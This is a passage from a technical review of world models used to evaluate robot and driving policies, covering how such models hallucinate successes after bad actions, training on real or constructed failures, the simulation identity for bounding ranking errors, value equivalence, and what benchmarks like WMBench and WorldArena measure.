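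Pairs of examples that share a context but have different actions and opposite outcomes change this. A predictor that ignores the action has to give both examples the same probability. Its best choice is 50%, which costs $2\log 2$ per pair. With $m$ such pairs among $n$ examples, its average loss is at least

$$\frac{2m}{n}\log 2,$$

or about 0.14 for 100 pairs among 1,000 examples. A predictor that uses the action can bring the loss on those pairs close to zero. The proof shows what the training data permit, not what a real network learns. A network may still learn something about missed grasps in one scene from related scenes.

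Models that learn from videos of people have a further problem, because another program has to estimate the actions. That program may use frames from after the contact and label an ambiguous pinch as a firm grasp because the cup then rises. The estimated action then already contains information about the outcome. Yu and colleagues say that resetting the scene generally doesn't solve this problem if the actions are still estimated. They recommend running different actions from the same reset scene on a system that controls the actions directly.

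A strict counterfactual is harder to estimate because it also holds the chance events of one episode fixed. In 2019, Michael Oberst and David Sontag built on work by Buesing and colleagues and applied the idea to simulated sepsis treatment. They showed that when outcomes fall into categories, several counterfactual answers can fit the same probabilities, so they had to add an assumption to choose one.

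Evaluators that use video models generally predict the effects of an intervention, not what would have happened in a particular past run, and they average over rollouts with fresh random noise. Xu and colleagues call their altered demonstrations "counterfactual", but these are also new runs from a restored scene. On real hardware, the restored scene may not match the original exactly.

### How strongly predictions favour success

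Quevedo and colleagues measured the effect of unfamiliar actions in the first version of WorldGym. They tested OpenVLA, whose own rollouts formed part of the world model's training data, and then added random noise to its actions. The LIBERO simulator supplied the true success rates:

| Policy | Success in the simulator | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, average of four task groups | 0.67 | 0.42 |
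| OpenVLA with noise of 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| OpenVLA with noise of 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA with noise of 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The world model underrated the familiar policy on all four groups of tasks and overrated the noisy versions, though it ranked the noisy versions in the correct order. But the least noisy version, which nearly always failed in the simulator, scored higher in the world model than the original policy. The standard error of its score is 0.15, so the reversal may be due to chance. Even so, the two policies were nearly 60 points apart in the simulator, and the world model did not show that gap. The judge, GPT-4o, probably didn't cause the high scores, since it had passed none of the failed attempts in LIBERO's own video.

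Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, looked at how objects move when a grasp goes wrong. They tested five pretrained world models on about 1,200 simulated clips, half of them related to failures, and tracked points on the objects and the gripper. Their baseline repeated the first frame, so nothing moved. The best model's average error for objects was only 10.4% lower than the baseline's, and two models did worse than the baseline.

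The gripper's motion was often much more accurate than the object's. For Cosmos3 Nano, one of the five models, the gripper error was 5.9 pixels, compared with 9.5 for the frozen frame. The object error was 9.1 pixels, compared with 9.4 for the frozen frame. In the rollouts, the arm roughly followed its commands, but objects tended to stay where they were even when the real gripper had pushed or turned them. Such rollouts might pass a check of the arm's path even though they aren't action-faithful.

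Zhao and colleagues also took 100 pairs of action sequences that started from the same image and measured how well the model predicted the difference between the two futures. Cosmos3 Nano had an error of 7.4 (in thousandths of a squared pixel difference), which is worse than the 6.1 for the frozen frame, which predicts no difference at all. The measure can penalize an object drawn slightly out of place more than one that never moves, but this is still a poor result for a model meant to compare actions.

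Xu and colleagues found more direct evidence of optimism on a real robot arm. They first adapted Ctrl-World to the scene using successful demonstrations of moving a cup. They then altered the demonstrated actions, ran them on the robot and kept the runs that failed. To score the model's prediction for an action sequence $a$, they compared its final image $\hat z$ with images of the real success $y^+$ and the real failure $y^-$:

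$$s(a) = d(\hat z, y^-) - d(\hat z, y^+),$$

where $d$ is a distance between compressed images. A positive score means that the prediction looks more like the success. Of 71 failures, 65 had positive scores. On a separate set of 15 failures, the measure classified 13 predictions as successes, while a majority of three human raters saw success in only eight. The measure therefore exaggerates the problem, but a model that shows success for half of the failed actions is still badly biased.

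Adding some failures to the training data doesn't guarantee that a world model will predict outcomes correctly. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded real robots making several attempts per episode, replayed the same actions in world models, and compared the predicted outcomes with the real ones. About 40% of the attempts in the test recordings failed. In the recordings used to adapt the models to one of the robots, AgiBot G2, about 20% of the attempts failed or were clumsy.

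The best model on that robot, GE-Sim 2.0, scored 81 out of 100 for keeping the robot and objects in the right places over the first 30 seconds, and 73 for reproducing the physical outcome. Over whole episodes of about two minutes, where drift also matters, it scored 73 and 60. On recordings of a policy controlling the robot, it scored 79 for position but only 57 for outcomes, while IRASim scored 52 and 62. The outcome scores have margins of error of about seven points, so IRASim's lead there may be due to chance, but GE-Sim 2.0 clearly had no advantage in outcomes comparable to its 27-point lead in position. The outcome score combines successful and failed attempts, so it doesn't show how many of the errors were hallucinated successes.

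### Crashes that disappear

Driving models have the same problem because recordings of competent drivers contain very few crashes. According to *AD-R1*, a 2026 paper on training driving policies, optimistic world models tend to make other road users vanish when the car is about to hit them, so a dangerous plan looks safe.

AD-R1's world model predicts a three-dimensional grid of occupied space instead of video. It takes two seconds of history and predicts the next three seconds in cells 40 centimetres wide. To teach it about crashes, the researchers altered recorded drives so that the car drifts towards a chosen collision point. At step $k$ of $K$, they set its position to

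$$p_k = (1-\gamma_k)\,p_k^{\text{inertial}} + \gamma_k\,p_k^{\text{intercept}}, \qquad \gamma_k = (k/K)^2.$$

The first term continues the car's existing motion, and the second moves the car straight toward the target. Because $\gamma_k$ grows slowly at first, the result resembles a gradual loss of control rather than a sudden swerve. The 1,800 constructed clips include collisions with vehicles, pedestrians and fixed objects, as well as departures from the road.

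The Risk Foreseeing Benchmark tests whether a model predicts the danger when a car follows an unsafe path, using 450 clips of such driving. One metric, failure IoU, compares the predicted and true occupied cells around that path. The score is low if the model replaces a wall or another car with empty space. A second metric measures whether vehicles and pedestrians keep their correct shape and position, so it also detects road users that disappear.

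The share of constructed crashes in training made a large difference:

| Real to constructed clips | Whole-scene overlap | Failure IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 100:0 | 21.0 | 14.2 |
| 90:10 | 35.4 | 38.1 |
| 80:20 | 40.2 | 45.9 |
| 50:50 | 38.5 | 46.1 |

Most of the gain came from the first 10%. Increasing the share from 20% to 50% barely improved failure IoU and slightly reduced accuracy across the whole scene, which the researchers attribute to the constructed clips' simplified physics. The benchmark's crashes are also constructed with simplified physics, so a high score shows that the model predicts obstacles in the car's path, but not that it can predict how a real collision would unfold. ReSim uses simulated hazardous driving for a similar purpose.

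### DreamTrue's training without real outcomes

Running bad actions on real robots takes time and may damage equipment. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by checking only whether a generated future is physically plausible. If an object rises after the gripper has missed it, a viewer can see the error without knowing what would really have happened.

Li and colleagues built DreamTrue by further training a pretrained video model on 2,232 hours of real and simulated robot recordings. The model receives actions as rendered images of the moving robot. They first corrected errors in the recorded camera positions so that the rendered robot lines up with the real one. On recordings of AgiBot robots, this correction reduced the average error in the gripper's position from 7.7 to 4.6 pixels.

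They then create unfamiliar actions from recorded ones:

1. Take a recorded movement and keep its starting image, starting pose and written instruction.
2. Shift or rotate the gripper's final pose.
3. Draw a new path from the starting pose to the altered endpoint.
4. Calculate the joint movements needed to follow that path, and discard it if the robot can't make them.

The new path may miss the object, strike it at an angle or reach a different one. Nobody runs this path on a robot, so there is no real video to compare with.

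Instead, Li and colleagues train a scorer on human labels. Annotators marked three kinds of defect in videos from DreamTrue and seven other world models: defects in the robot, such as a duplicated arm; defects in objects, such as a cup that vanishes or changes shape; and interaction defects, where an object's motion doesn't fit the contact, such as rising after a missed grasp. Real recordings served as examples without defects. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter VLM on 31,600 videos to give a probability $p^k$ for each kind of defect $k$. On 4,893 held-out videos, it agreed with the human label for interaction defects 83% of the time.

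The last stage uses reinforcement learning to make defects less common. For each action sequence, the world model generates a group of videos, and each video $i$ earns the reward

$$R_i^k = -p_i^k$$

for each kind of defect. When the actions come from a real recording, the video also earns a reward for matching the recorded pixels. Li and colleagues normalize each reward within the group and add them up:

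$$\tilde A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{R_i^k - \mu^k}{\sigma^k},$$

where $\mu^k$ and $\sigma^k$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. The defect rewards each have a weight $w_k$ of 1, and the pixel reward has a weight of 0.5. After rescaling these totals across the batch, training makes videos with high totals more likely and those with low totals less likely. All the videos in a group show the same actions, so the model doesn't earn a reward just because the actions were easy.

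To test the result, Li and colleagues altered recorded actions in 160 cases across 54 tasks. Three annotators, who didn't know which model had made each video, looked for defects, and the majority decided. The table compares these results with each model's pixel accuracy on ordinary recordings:

| Model | PSNR on recorded actions | Interaction defects on altered actions |
|---|---|---|
| EnerVerse-AC | 19.2 | 48.1% |
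| Genie Envisioner | 20.7 | 54.4% |
| DreamDojo | 19.3 | 16.3% |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 19.9 | 7.5% |
| DreamTrue before reinforcement learning | 22.7 | 48.1% |
| DreamTrue after reinforcement learning | 23.1 | 6.3% |

Before reinforcement learning, DreamTrue matched recorded video better than all four rival models, and its gripper followed the altered actions more closely than theirs did. However, 77 of the 160 videos contained interaction defects, and 51 contained object defects. Open-loop scores on ordinary recordings did not reveal these defects, because those recordings mostly contain actions and outcomes that the model already predicts well. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of videos with interaction defects to 10 and the number with object defects to 5.

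GE-Sim 2.0, which doesn't use DreamTrue's reinforcement learning, produced 12 defective videos to DreamTrue's 10. That difference is too small to show that either model produces fewer defects. Reinforcement learning greatly improved DreamTrue, but it isn't the only way to reach a low defect rate.

### What a plausibility scorer cannot verify

A video can be free of visible defects and still show the wrong outcome. Suppose the gripper catches only the edge of a cup. Whether the cup rises or slips out depends on its weight and the friction of the fingers. If it slips in 70% of real attempts but only 10% of generated ones, the estimated success rate is far too high, even though every video may look plausible. Two policies that differ mainly in how well they centre their grasps could then get nearly the same score.

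DreamTrue's scorer can't correct this, since it receives neither the actions nor the real outcome. The reward could even make it worse, because if the scorer flags defects more often in generated slips than in generated lifts, training will make generated slips rarer, however common real ones are. Li and colleagues point out that when contact is hidden, the scorer could reward an interaction that looks plausible but is physically wrong. Their defect test has the same limitation, because the human annotators also judged visible plausibility.

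Li and colleagues checked outcomes in a separate test, using the RoboTwin 2.0 physics simulator as the reference. Four VLAs each made 60 attempts at three two-arm tasks. DreamTrue and Ctrl-World then generated videos by replaying the recorded actions open-loop, and people judged whether the videos showed success.

| Measure | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in success rate | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |
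| Failures shown as successes | 26 of 144 | 12 of 144 |
| Successes shown as failures | 13 of 96 | 11 of 96 |

DreamTrue was better mainly because it hallucinated fewer successes. It isn't clear how much of this advantage came from reinforcement learning, since Li and colleagues didn't include the earlier version of DreamTrue in this test. DreamTrue had also trained on recordings from RoboTwin, while Ctrl-World was developed on DROID. Because the actions came from the simulator, the test doesn't show how the policies would have reacted to DreamTrue's own video.

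### Training on failures with known outcomes

Other methods give the model the actual results of bad actions. They differ mostly in where the actions and outcomes come from:

| Method | Bad or unusual actions | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| DreamTrue | Altered recordings | None, only a plausibility score |
| AD-R1 | Constructed paths into obstacles | Simplified physics |
| Zhao and colleagues | Altered grasps | Physics simulator |
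| Xu and colleagues | Altered demonstrations | Simulator or real robot |
| *FACT* | Failed policy rollouts | Recorded video and progress |

Zhao and colleagues generated about 62,000 simulated trajectories by shifting or rotating successful grasps, or by closing the gripper at the wrong time. They trained the network on a selection of clips, nearly half of which came from failures. They also added two training objectives that use the simulator's exact record of where everything is. One gives more weight to the region around the contact, which tends to have little effect on ordinary training because it covers so few pixels. The other trains the network to track the same points on an object's surface from frame to frame.

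For Cosmos3 Nano, the average object error fell by 28%. The new data alone reduced it by 25%, so the extra objectives contributed relatively little. The error in predicting the difference between two actions' outcomes fell by 43%, to clearly below the frozen frame's. After the same kind of training, DreamDojo's gripper error fell, but its object error rose from 9.6 to 11.8 pixels.

A model also needs successful examples. When Zhao and colleagues replaced half of the clips of successful holding with clips of closed grippers failing to secure an object, the object error on such failures fell by 18%. The error on successful holding rose slightly, from 7.1 to 7.3 pixels. A model trained on too few secure grasps might start to predict that objects will drop when a real robot would hold them.

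Xu and colleagues show why it matters to run altered actions before labelling them. They changed successful demonstrations in six ways, such as gripping too weakly, releasing too early or tilting the wrist, and ran the altered sequences in LIBERO. Of the 822 in their training set, 580 still succeeded.

They used these runs to retrain Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future images and gives each predicted future a value between 0 and 1. Before retraining, the model gave 79% of 484 held-out failures a value above 0.5. Ordinary further training did not change this share, but training on the new data lowered it to 30%, with a range of 30% to 43% across four training runs. The chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher value than a randomly chosen failure rose from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 74%.

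The generated video improved much less than the values. On 231 of the failures, the share with an optimistic value fell from 73% to 28%, but the share whose predicted image looked more like a success fell only from 56% to 45%. Video given to an evaluator would therefore still contain many hallucinated successes. On the real robot, where Xu and colleagues retrained Ctrl-World, the video improved more. The share of failed cup movements that looked like successes fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30.

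Lower optimism can also be misleading, because a model that predicts failure for everything is never optimistic. On LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks, the retrained Cosmos Policy gave only 2.5% of failures a value above 0.5, but also gave 99% of successes a value of 0.5 or less. Xu and colleagues produced a milder version of the same problem by labelling all the altered sequences as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded. The average gap in value between successes and failures was then 0.10, compared with 0.28 when the labels were correct. Any test for hallucinated success should therefore also include successful actions.

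Failures that policies produce on their own are easier to collect, but a model may learn less from them about the effect of an action. Xu and colleagues compared 140 such failures with 140 altered demonstrations that had failed, keeping the rest of the training setup the same. The gap in value was 0.014 with the policy failures and 0.124 with the altered demonstrations. Altered demonstrations share their early actions with a success, so they closely resemble the matched pairs in the proof. But the two sets also contained different kinds of failure, so the shared early actions may not explain the whole difference.

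*FACT* (2026), by Peng, Liang and colleagues, uses failed rollouts. Its model predicts future video and task progress from the actions the robot carried out, so a failed rollout is a valid example of what bad actions cause. Peng and colleagues report fewer hallucinated successes under bad actions, and better results as they added more failures. PlayWorld trains more broadly, on robots' autonomous play, which can include contacts that no demonstrator would choose.

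Training a world model on failures can harm its performance when the same network also serves as the policy, because it may learn to imitate the failed actions. After Xu and colleagues retrained Cosmos Policy on altered grasps in another simulator, its successes in 30 attempts fell from 28 to 17 at opening a drawer and from 30 to 23 at closing a double door. When they stopped training the network to reproduce the failed actions, it opened the drawer 20 times and closed the door all 30 times.

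Training on one kind of failure doesn't reliably prepare a model for another. Xu and colleagues left each of five kinds of alteration out of training in turn, then tested the model on the missing kind. The model's optimism about early releases still fell substantially. Its optimism about tilted wrists fell slightly on one set of failures, from 83% to 75%, but rose on another, from 58% to 70%. On the real robot, retraining on failed cup movements improved the model almost not at all when the task changed to picking up a cube.

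## How accurate must a world model be to rank policies correctly?

Suppose one policy succeeds in 70% of real trials and another in 50%. A world model that predicts 45% and 30% is wrong by 25 and 20 points, but it ranks the policies correctly. A model that predicts 60% and 65% has smaller errors, 10 and 15 points, but it ranks the weaker policy first.

Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's real success rate, $\hat J(\pi)$ for the predicted one and $e(\pi) = J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)$ for the error. If $\pi$ is the better policy and $\mu$ the weaker one, the predicted gap is

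$$\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\mu) = \big[J(\pi) - J(\mu)\big] - \big[e(\pi) - e(\mu)\big].$$

A model ranks the two policies correctly as long as the differential error (the last bracket) is smaller than the true gap. For the first model, this error is 25 − 20 = 5 points, well below the true gap of 20. The second model underrates the better policy by 10 points and overrates the weaker one by 15, so its differential error is 25 points and it ranks them in the wrong order.

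The accuracy a world model needs depends on how close the policies it compares are in performance. If its errors on two policies differ by 5 points, it will still rank them correctly when their true scores are 20 points apart, but it can reverse the ranking of two versions of a policy that are 3 points apart.

### Tracing the error to single steps

*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* starts from the simulation identity, a standard result in reinforcement learning that breaks the error in a policy's estimated value into contributions from individual steps.

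The first is the Bellman model residual. Let $\hat V^\pi(s)$ be the score that the model expects policy $\pi$ to earn from state $s$ onwards. Now let the real world supply the next step, and go back to the model's forecast for everything after it. The residual is how much the expected score changes:

$$\hat b^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) - \hat r(s,a) + \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\,\hat V^\pi(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat P}\,\hat V^\pi(s')\Big).$$

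Here $r$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, so the judge's errors appear as the difference between them. $P$ and $\hat P$ are the real and learned distributions of the next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

The second ingredient is the policy's occupancy, $d^\pi$. This is the share of its steps that the policy spends in each state taking each action when it runs in the real world, again with less weight on later steps. The identity is

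$$J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[\hat b^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

We can see why by starting with a rollout that takes place entirely in the model and replacing its steps with real ones, one at a time from the first. Each replacement changes the expected score by the residual at the point the real robot has reached. Once every step is real, the expected score is the true value, so the residuals add up to the total error. For an episode of $T$ steps without discounting, the same argument works with $T$ in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$ if the state includes the time step.

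Suppose a gripper that closes off-centre on a bar lifts it 40% of the time in reality but 90% of the time in the model. In the model, the policy finishes the task with probability 0.8 after a lift and 0.1 after a miss. Ignoring discounting, the residual is (0.4 − 0.9) × (0.8 − 0.1) = −0.35, so each such grasp inflates the policy's estimated chance of success in that episode by 35 percentage points. If the model gets the tablecloth's colour wrong and this changes neither the policy's behaviour nor its chance of success, the residual is zero.

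Subtracting the identity for one policy from the identity for the other gives the differential error:

$$e(\pi) - e(\mu) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[\hat b^\pi\big] - \mathbb{E}_{d^\mu}\big[\hat b^\mu\big]\Big).$$

If the stronger policy grasps off-centre in 20% of episodes and the weaker one in 60%, the model overrates the stronger policy by 7 points and the weaker one by 21, so the true gap of 20 points shrinks to 6. If the weaker policy grasps off-centre in 80% of episodes, the model overrates it by 28 points and the ranking reverses, even though the model makes the same mistake for both policies.

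### When shared errors cancel

The paper turns this into a bound by splitting each policy's residual into a part $c(s,a)$ that both policies share and a remainder. Adding and subtracting $c$, and then taking absolute values, gives

$$\big|e(\pi) - e(\mu)\big| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big|\hat b^\pi - c\big| + \mathbb{E}_{d^\mu}\big|\hat b^\mu - c\big| + \big|\langle d^\pi - d^\mu,\, c\rangle\big|\Big).$$

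The first two terms measure the error specific to each policy. The third is the difference between the average shared error where one policy goes and where the other goes. If the predicted gap is larger than the right-hand side, the predicted order must be correct. Any bounded function can serve as $c$, so we can choose the one that gives the tightest bound. Setting $c = 0$ gives the cruder method of adding the two policies' absolute errors.

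A simpler version is easier to put numbers into. If the two residuals never differ from $c$ by more than $\epsilon_\pi$ and $\epsilon_\mu$, then

$$\big|e(\pi) - e(\mu)\big| \le \frac{\epsilon_\pi + \epsilon_\mu + \text{span}(c)\,\text{TV}(d^\pi, d^\mu)}{1-\gamma},$$

where span is the difference between the largest and smallest values of $c$. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the policies visit the same situations equally often and 1 if they never overlap.

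Suppose the model that predicted 45% and 30% was run on episodes of 100 steps. Its errors of 25 and 20 points then come from average residuals of 0.0025 and 0.0020 per step. Suppose also that the shared part ranges from 0.0010 to 0.0035, each policy's residuals stay within 0.0002 of it, and the total variation distance is 0.2. The bound is 100 × (0.0002 + 0.0002 + 0.0025 × 0.2) = 0.09, or 9 points. The predicted gap is 15 points, so the predicted order must be correct. With $c = 0$ the bound would be 45 points, and a 15-point gap would be too small to establish the order.

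When two policies are compared, a model error that is the same at every step always cancels, whatever its size and whichever situations the policies reach. If the error varies with the situation, it cancels only if both policies meet the same situations equally often, as the off-centre grasps showed.

Errors can also fail to cancel when both policies meet the same situation, because the residual depends on what the policy does next. In the grasping example, a policy that gives up after a miss has a residual of −0.35. For a policy that tries again, the model might predict a 60% chance of success after a miss, rather than the 10% for the policy that gives up. The residual is then (0.4 − 0.9) × (0.8 − 0.6) = −0.10, because a false lift matters less when the robot would probably have picked up the bar on its next attempt. A world model that predicts false lifts therefore biases the ranking towards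 policies that can't recover from a miss.

The paper predicts that ranking should be easiest between nearby checkpoints of one policy, because they tend to visit the same states and encounter the same errors. This is plausible but not dependable. In the paper's own test of 45 simulated policies, errors cancelled best between policies from the same training run on one task, but on the other task they cancelled worst between such policies.

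Both kinds of error appear in Li and colleagues' comparison of DreamTrue with Ctrl-World. Across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty, the line that best fits Ctrl-World's predictions is $\hat y = 0.919x + 0.087$, where $x$ is the true success rate. On that line, policies with true success rates of 70% and 50% would score about 73% and 55%. Most of the overestimate cancels when the two policies are compared, so the gap narrows only from 20 points to about 18.

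But Ctrl-World's average error was 12.9 points, while its line was only about 5 points too high at the average success rate of 40%. Most of the error therefore varied from one combination to another, and this variation can change a ranking. Some of it was between tasks, which wouldn't affect a comparison of policies on the same task. DreamTrue's line was close to the diagonal, and its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.937 with the true success rates.

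Engineers can't calculate the bound for a new world model, because the residual depends on the real transition probabilities, which nobody knows for a robot handling objects. They can estimate the differential error only with real trials. The identity also assumes that the real world and the model share the same set of states, and that each state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, which a few camera frames may not.

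### Accuracy where it affects the outcome

Engineers usually train a world model to predict recorded data as closely as possible, which gives no special weight to the errors that change a policy's score. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem and measured it on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run. The researchers trained 1,000 models for the first task and 2,400 for the second, and had a planner use each model to choose actions. They compared the planner's reward with the model's likelihood, the probability the model assigned to the next states in a set of recordings.

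Models with a higher likelihood on recordings of expert behaviour tended to lead to higher reward, but there was no clear relationship between likelihood and reward on data covering the whole range of states. Lambert and colleagues then took one cart-pole model and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood slightly improved. The planned movements looked much the same except at one moment, where a small change in the prediction led to a different action.

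A planner is especially sensitive to such changes because one wrong prediction can alter what the robot does. Rankings should be more robust because they average over many episodes, but the simulation identity shows why the mismatch affects them too. Likelihood counts every prediction error in the training data, whereas a policy's score depends only on errors that change the expected outcome in situations the policy reaches.

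Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training examples near the expert's path. This helped the planner learn from small datasets, but performance fell when the training data stayed too close to that path. A model used to rank policies must be accurate over an even wider region, because it must also predict what happens when the weakest policy in the comparison makes mistakes.

Predictive accuracy is still a reasonable goal, since a model that predicted every step perfectly would have no residual anywhere. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that learning from single steps is theoretically optimal from a Bayesian perspective, and cites evidence that further gains in accuracy improve performance less and less. The mismatch matters in practice because data and network capacity are limited, so a model that uses them to predict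 the tablecloth has less left for the gripper.

The theory of value equivalence specifies what a model may get wrong. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, begin with the Bellman operator, which looks one step ahead:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\big],$$

where $A$ is the policy's action, $S'$ is the next state and $v$ is any function that gives each state a number. A model is value equivalent to the real world, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if this calculation gives the same answer in both. If the functions include $\hat V^\pi$, the residual averages to zero over the policy's actions in every state, and the predicted value of $\pi$ is exactly right.

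The requirement becomes stricter as the set of policies and functions grows, until only a perfect model satisfies it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) relax it in *Proper Value Equivalence*, requiring only that each chosen policy has the same value in the model as in the real world. They prove that if a feature of the state, such as the background of an image, doesn't affect those values, the model can let it change in any way. Even when the set includes every possible policy, many models qualify, and the best policy in any of them is also the best in the real world.

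Ranking a fixed list of policies requires even less accuracy. The model that predicted 45% and 30% fails the relaxed condition, since both values are wrong, but it still picks the right policy. This doesn't show that it would rank a third policy correctly, because that policy may reach situations where the model's errors are different.

The background does affect a policy's value when the policy works from camera images. In the Veo study, a new tablecloth lowered the best policy's real success rate. A world model in which the background drifts can therefore cause failures that wouldn't happen on the robot. This is one reason to expect a connection between visual quality and good evaluation.

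### What WMBench measured

WMBench, the benchmark that Ma and colleagues built alongside GigaWorld-1, tests which measurable properties of a world model correlate with accurate policy evaluation. It contains 2,989 pairs of real and generated trajectories from eight tasks, including some with soft objects. About half of the real trajectories came from people operating the robot remotely, and the rest came from checkpoints of the GigaBrain policy, which sometimes failed.

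More than 100 teams entered world models in a public challenge based on the benchmark. Ma and colleagues sampled 324,000 generated segments from the entries and chained them into closed-loop episodes of 20 to 30 segments, which makes roughly 11,000 to 16,000 full episodes. Annotators gave each episode the 0-to-3 score already described, which combines its outcome with its video quality. The team then calculated how well various automatic metrics correlated with this score across the entries:

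| Metric | What it measures | Correlation with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | Objects keep their appearance | 0.88 |
| Perspectivity | A VLM finds the 3D geometry plausible | 0.86 |
| Instruction following | A VLM finds that the video matches the instruction | 0.84 |
| Semantic alignment | Text descriptions of the real and generated videos agree | 0.11 |
| Interaction quality | A VLM finds the physical contact realistic | −0.11 |
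| Photometric consistency | Surface textures stay stable | −0.42 |
| Background consistency | The scene stays stable | −0.45 |

Ma and colleagues explain the last two negative values with the example of a frozen video, which has a perfectly stable background but ignores every action. This explanation doesn't fit their description of the metrics, which include a penalty meant to stop near-static videos from scoring well. Either the penalty was too weak or something else caused the negative correlations. Subject consistency has the same kind of penalty and correlates more strongly with the score than any other metric in the table.

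The positive correlations are hard to interpret because the score itself rewards visual quality. An episode earns two points for the right outcome and one for a clean video, so a world model's average score is

$$2p + q,$$

where $p$ is the share of episodes with the right outcome and $q$ is the share with good video. A model that always gets the outcome right but always produces flawed video scores 2.0. A model with clean video that gets 40% of the outcomes wrong scores 2.2. Metrics of visual quality would correlate with this score to some extent even if they had no connection with outcomes. "Good video" also requires the robot and objects to move as they did in the real trial, so the extra point isn't purely for appearance.

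The score also compares individual episodes with their real counterparts rather than ranking policies. The 100 entries probably include some that are poor in every respect, which would produce high correlations between almost any two measures of quality. A high correlation therefore wouldn't show that subject consistency can pick the better of two good models.

These results are in tension with the paper's main claim, stated in the abstract, that evaluator quality depends mainly on long, action-faithful rollouts and much less on short-term realism. Of the groups of metrics, visual fidelity correlates best with the score, at 0.78, followed by geometry at 0.71 and semantics at 0.59. Trajectory accuracy, the main test of whether the arm follows its commands, isn't among the six metrics that Ma and colleagues name as strongly correlated with the score.

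The two findings can both be true. A model whose objects keep their appearance for 30 segments must have handled a long rollout well, so subject consistency may partly measure stability over time. Other results in the study support the headline claim better. Several models that produced good short clips deteriorated over 40 seconds, and in closed-loop tests on four tasks, challenge entries often overestimated success because their videos looked plausible even when the actions were poor. GigaWorld-1 followed the real success rates more closely. These results suggest that realism is insufficient, but they don't establish how much action-faithfulness contributes by itself.

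The choice of metric also affects the paper's other conclusions. The paper reports a 14.9% improvement in "evaluator alignment" over one rival model, but this figure compares averages of six video metrics and doesn't measure agreement with real success rates. Ma and colleagues also conclude that adding general physics videos to the training data helps, because an average of seven metrics rose from 0.565 to 0.614. That gain came from photometric consistency, which they had found to be misleading. The average of the other six metrics fell slightly, from 0.619 to 0.612.

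*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured visual quality separately from usefulness. It scored 14 world models on 16 video metrics, many of which WMBench later borrowed. To measure usefulness, it ran policies of varying ability inside the models and compared their success rates with those in the RoboTwin simulator. It also tested the models as planners and as sources of training data. Models that produced good video often did not perform well on these tasks. The combined video score agreed well with people's opinions of the videos, so those opinions are also an unreliable guide to usefulness.

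### Testing what actions change

A more direct approach is to change the action and check whether the prediction changes correctly. Yu and colleagues propose starting from one history $h$, applying two actions $a$ and $a'$, and comparing the size of the difference in reality with its size in the model:

$$\Delta = d\big(\Phi(\tau^{a}), \Phi(\tau^{a'})\big), \qquad \hat\Delta = d\big(\Phi(\hat\tau^{a}), \Phi(\hat\tau^{a'})\big).$$

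Here $\tau$ is the real trajectory and $\hat\tau$ the generated one. The function $\Phi$ keeps only what matters for the task, such as object positions and contacts, and $d$ is a distance. Comparing $\Delta$ with $\hat\Delta$ suits ranking because an error that affects both futures equally cancels out. But the two can be equal even when the model predicts the wrong motion, for example if an action pushes a cup to the left and the model predicts that it moves equally far to the right. Yu and colleagues therefore also measure the distance between the real and predicted futures for each action.

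*WorldSimProbe* (2026) applied tests of this kind to six models. When it altered the actions by increasing amounts, the motion in the physics simulator changed progressively, but the motion the models generated often changed too little. A model can therefore respond to a changed action and still understate its effect. Two policies that differ slightly in their movements would then look more alike than they are. The models also followed actions less faithfully when the motion came from an episode unlike the one they were continuing, with an average Spearman correlation of −0.433 between fidelity and the size of the mismatch.

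Training can improve a model's response to actions. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) trained two world models, iVideoGPT and Ctrl-World, to predict the effects of actions more accurately. In its main comparison, both models improved in video quality and in the correlation between imagined and real success rates. Because both measures improved together, the result can't show whether better video quality caused the better evaluations. On real robots, agreement with success rates improved consistently, while the visual metrics improved in most cases but not all. This is modest evidence that the better evaluations didn't depend entirely on better video quality.

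### The ladder of evidence

Yu and colleagues arrange the various tests of world models in a ladder, from L0 to L7, according to how directly they bear on decisions:

| Level | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L0 Visual plausibility | Does the video look real? | FVD, image quality |
| L1 Logged-future prediction | Does it match what happened in a recording? | PSNR, LPIPS |
| L2 Semantic alignment | Does it fit the instruction and the scene? | VLM ratings |
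| L3 Physical plausibility | Does it obey physics and geometry? | Depth, contact and object permanence |
| L4 Action controllability | Do different actions have the right effects? | Several actions from one starting state |
| L5 Outcome fidelity | Does it predict success and progress correctly? | Errors in predicted success |
| L6 Policy ranking | Does it agree with real trials about policies? | Pearson correlation, MMRV |
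| L7 Planning and optimization | Does using it lead to better decisions? | Real success after planning or training |

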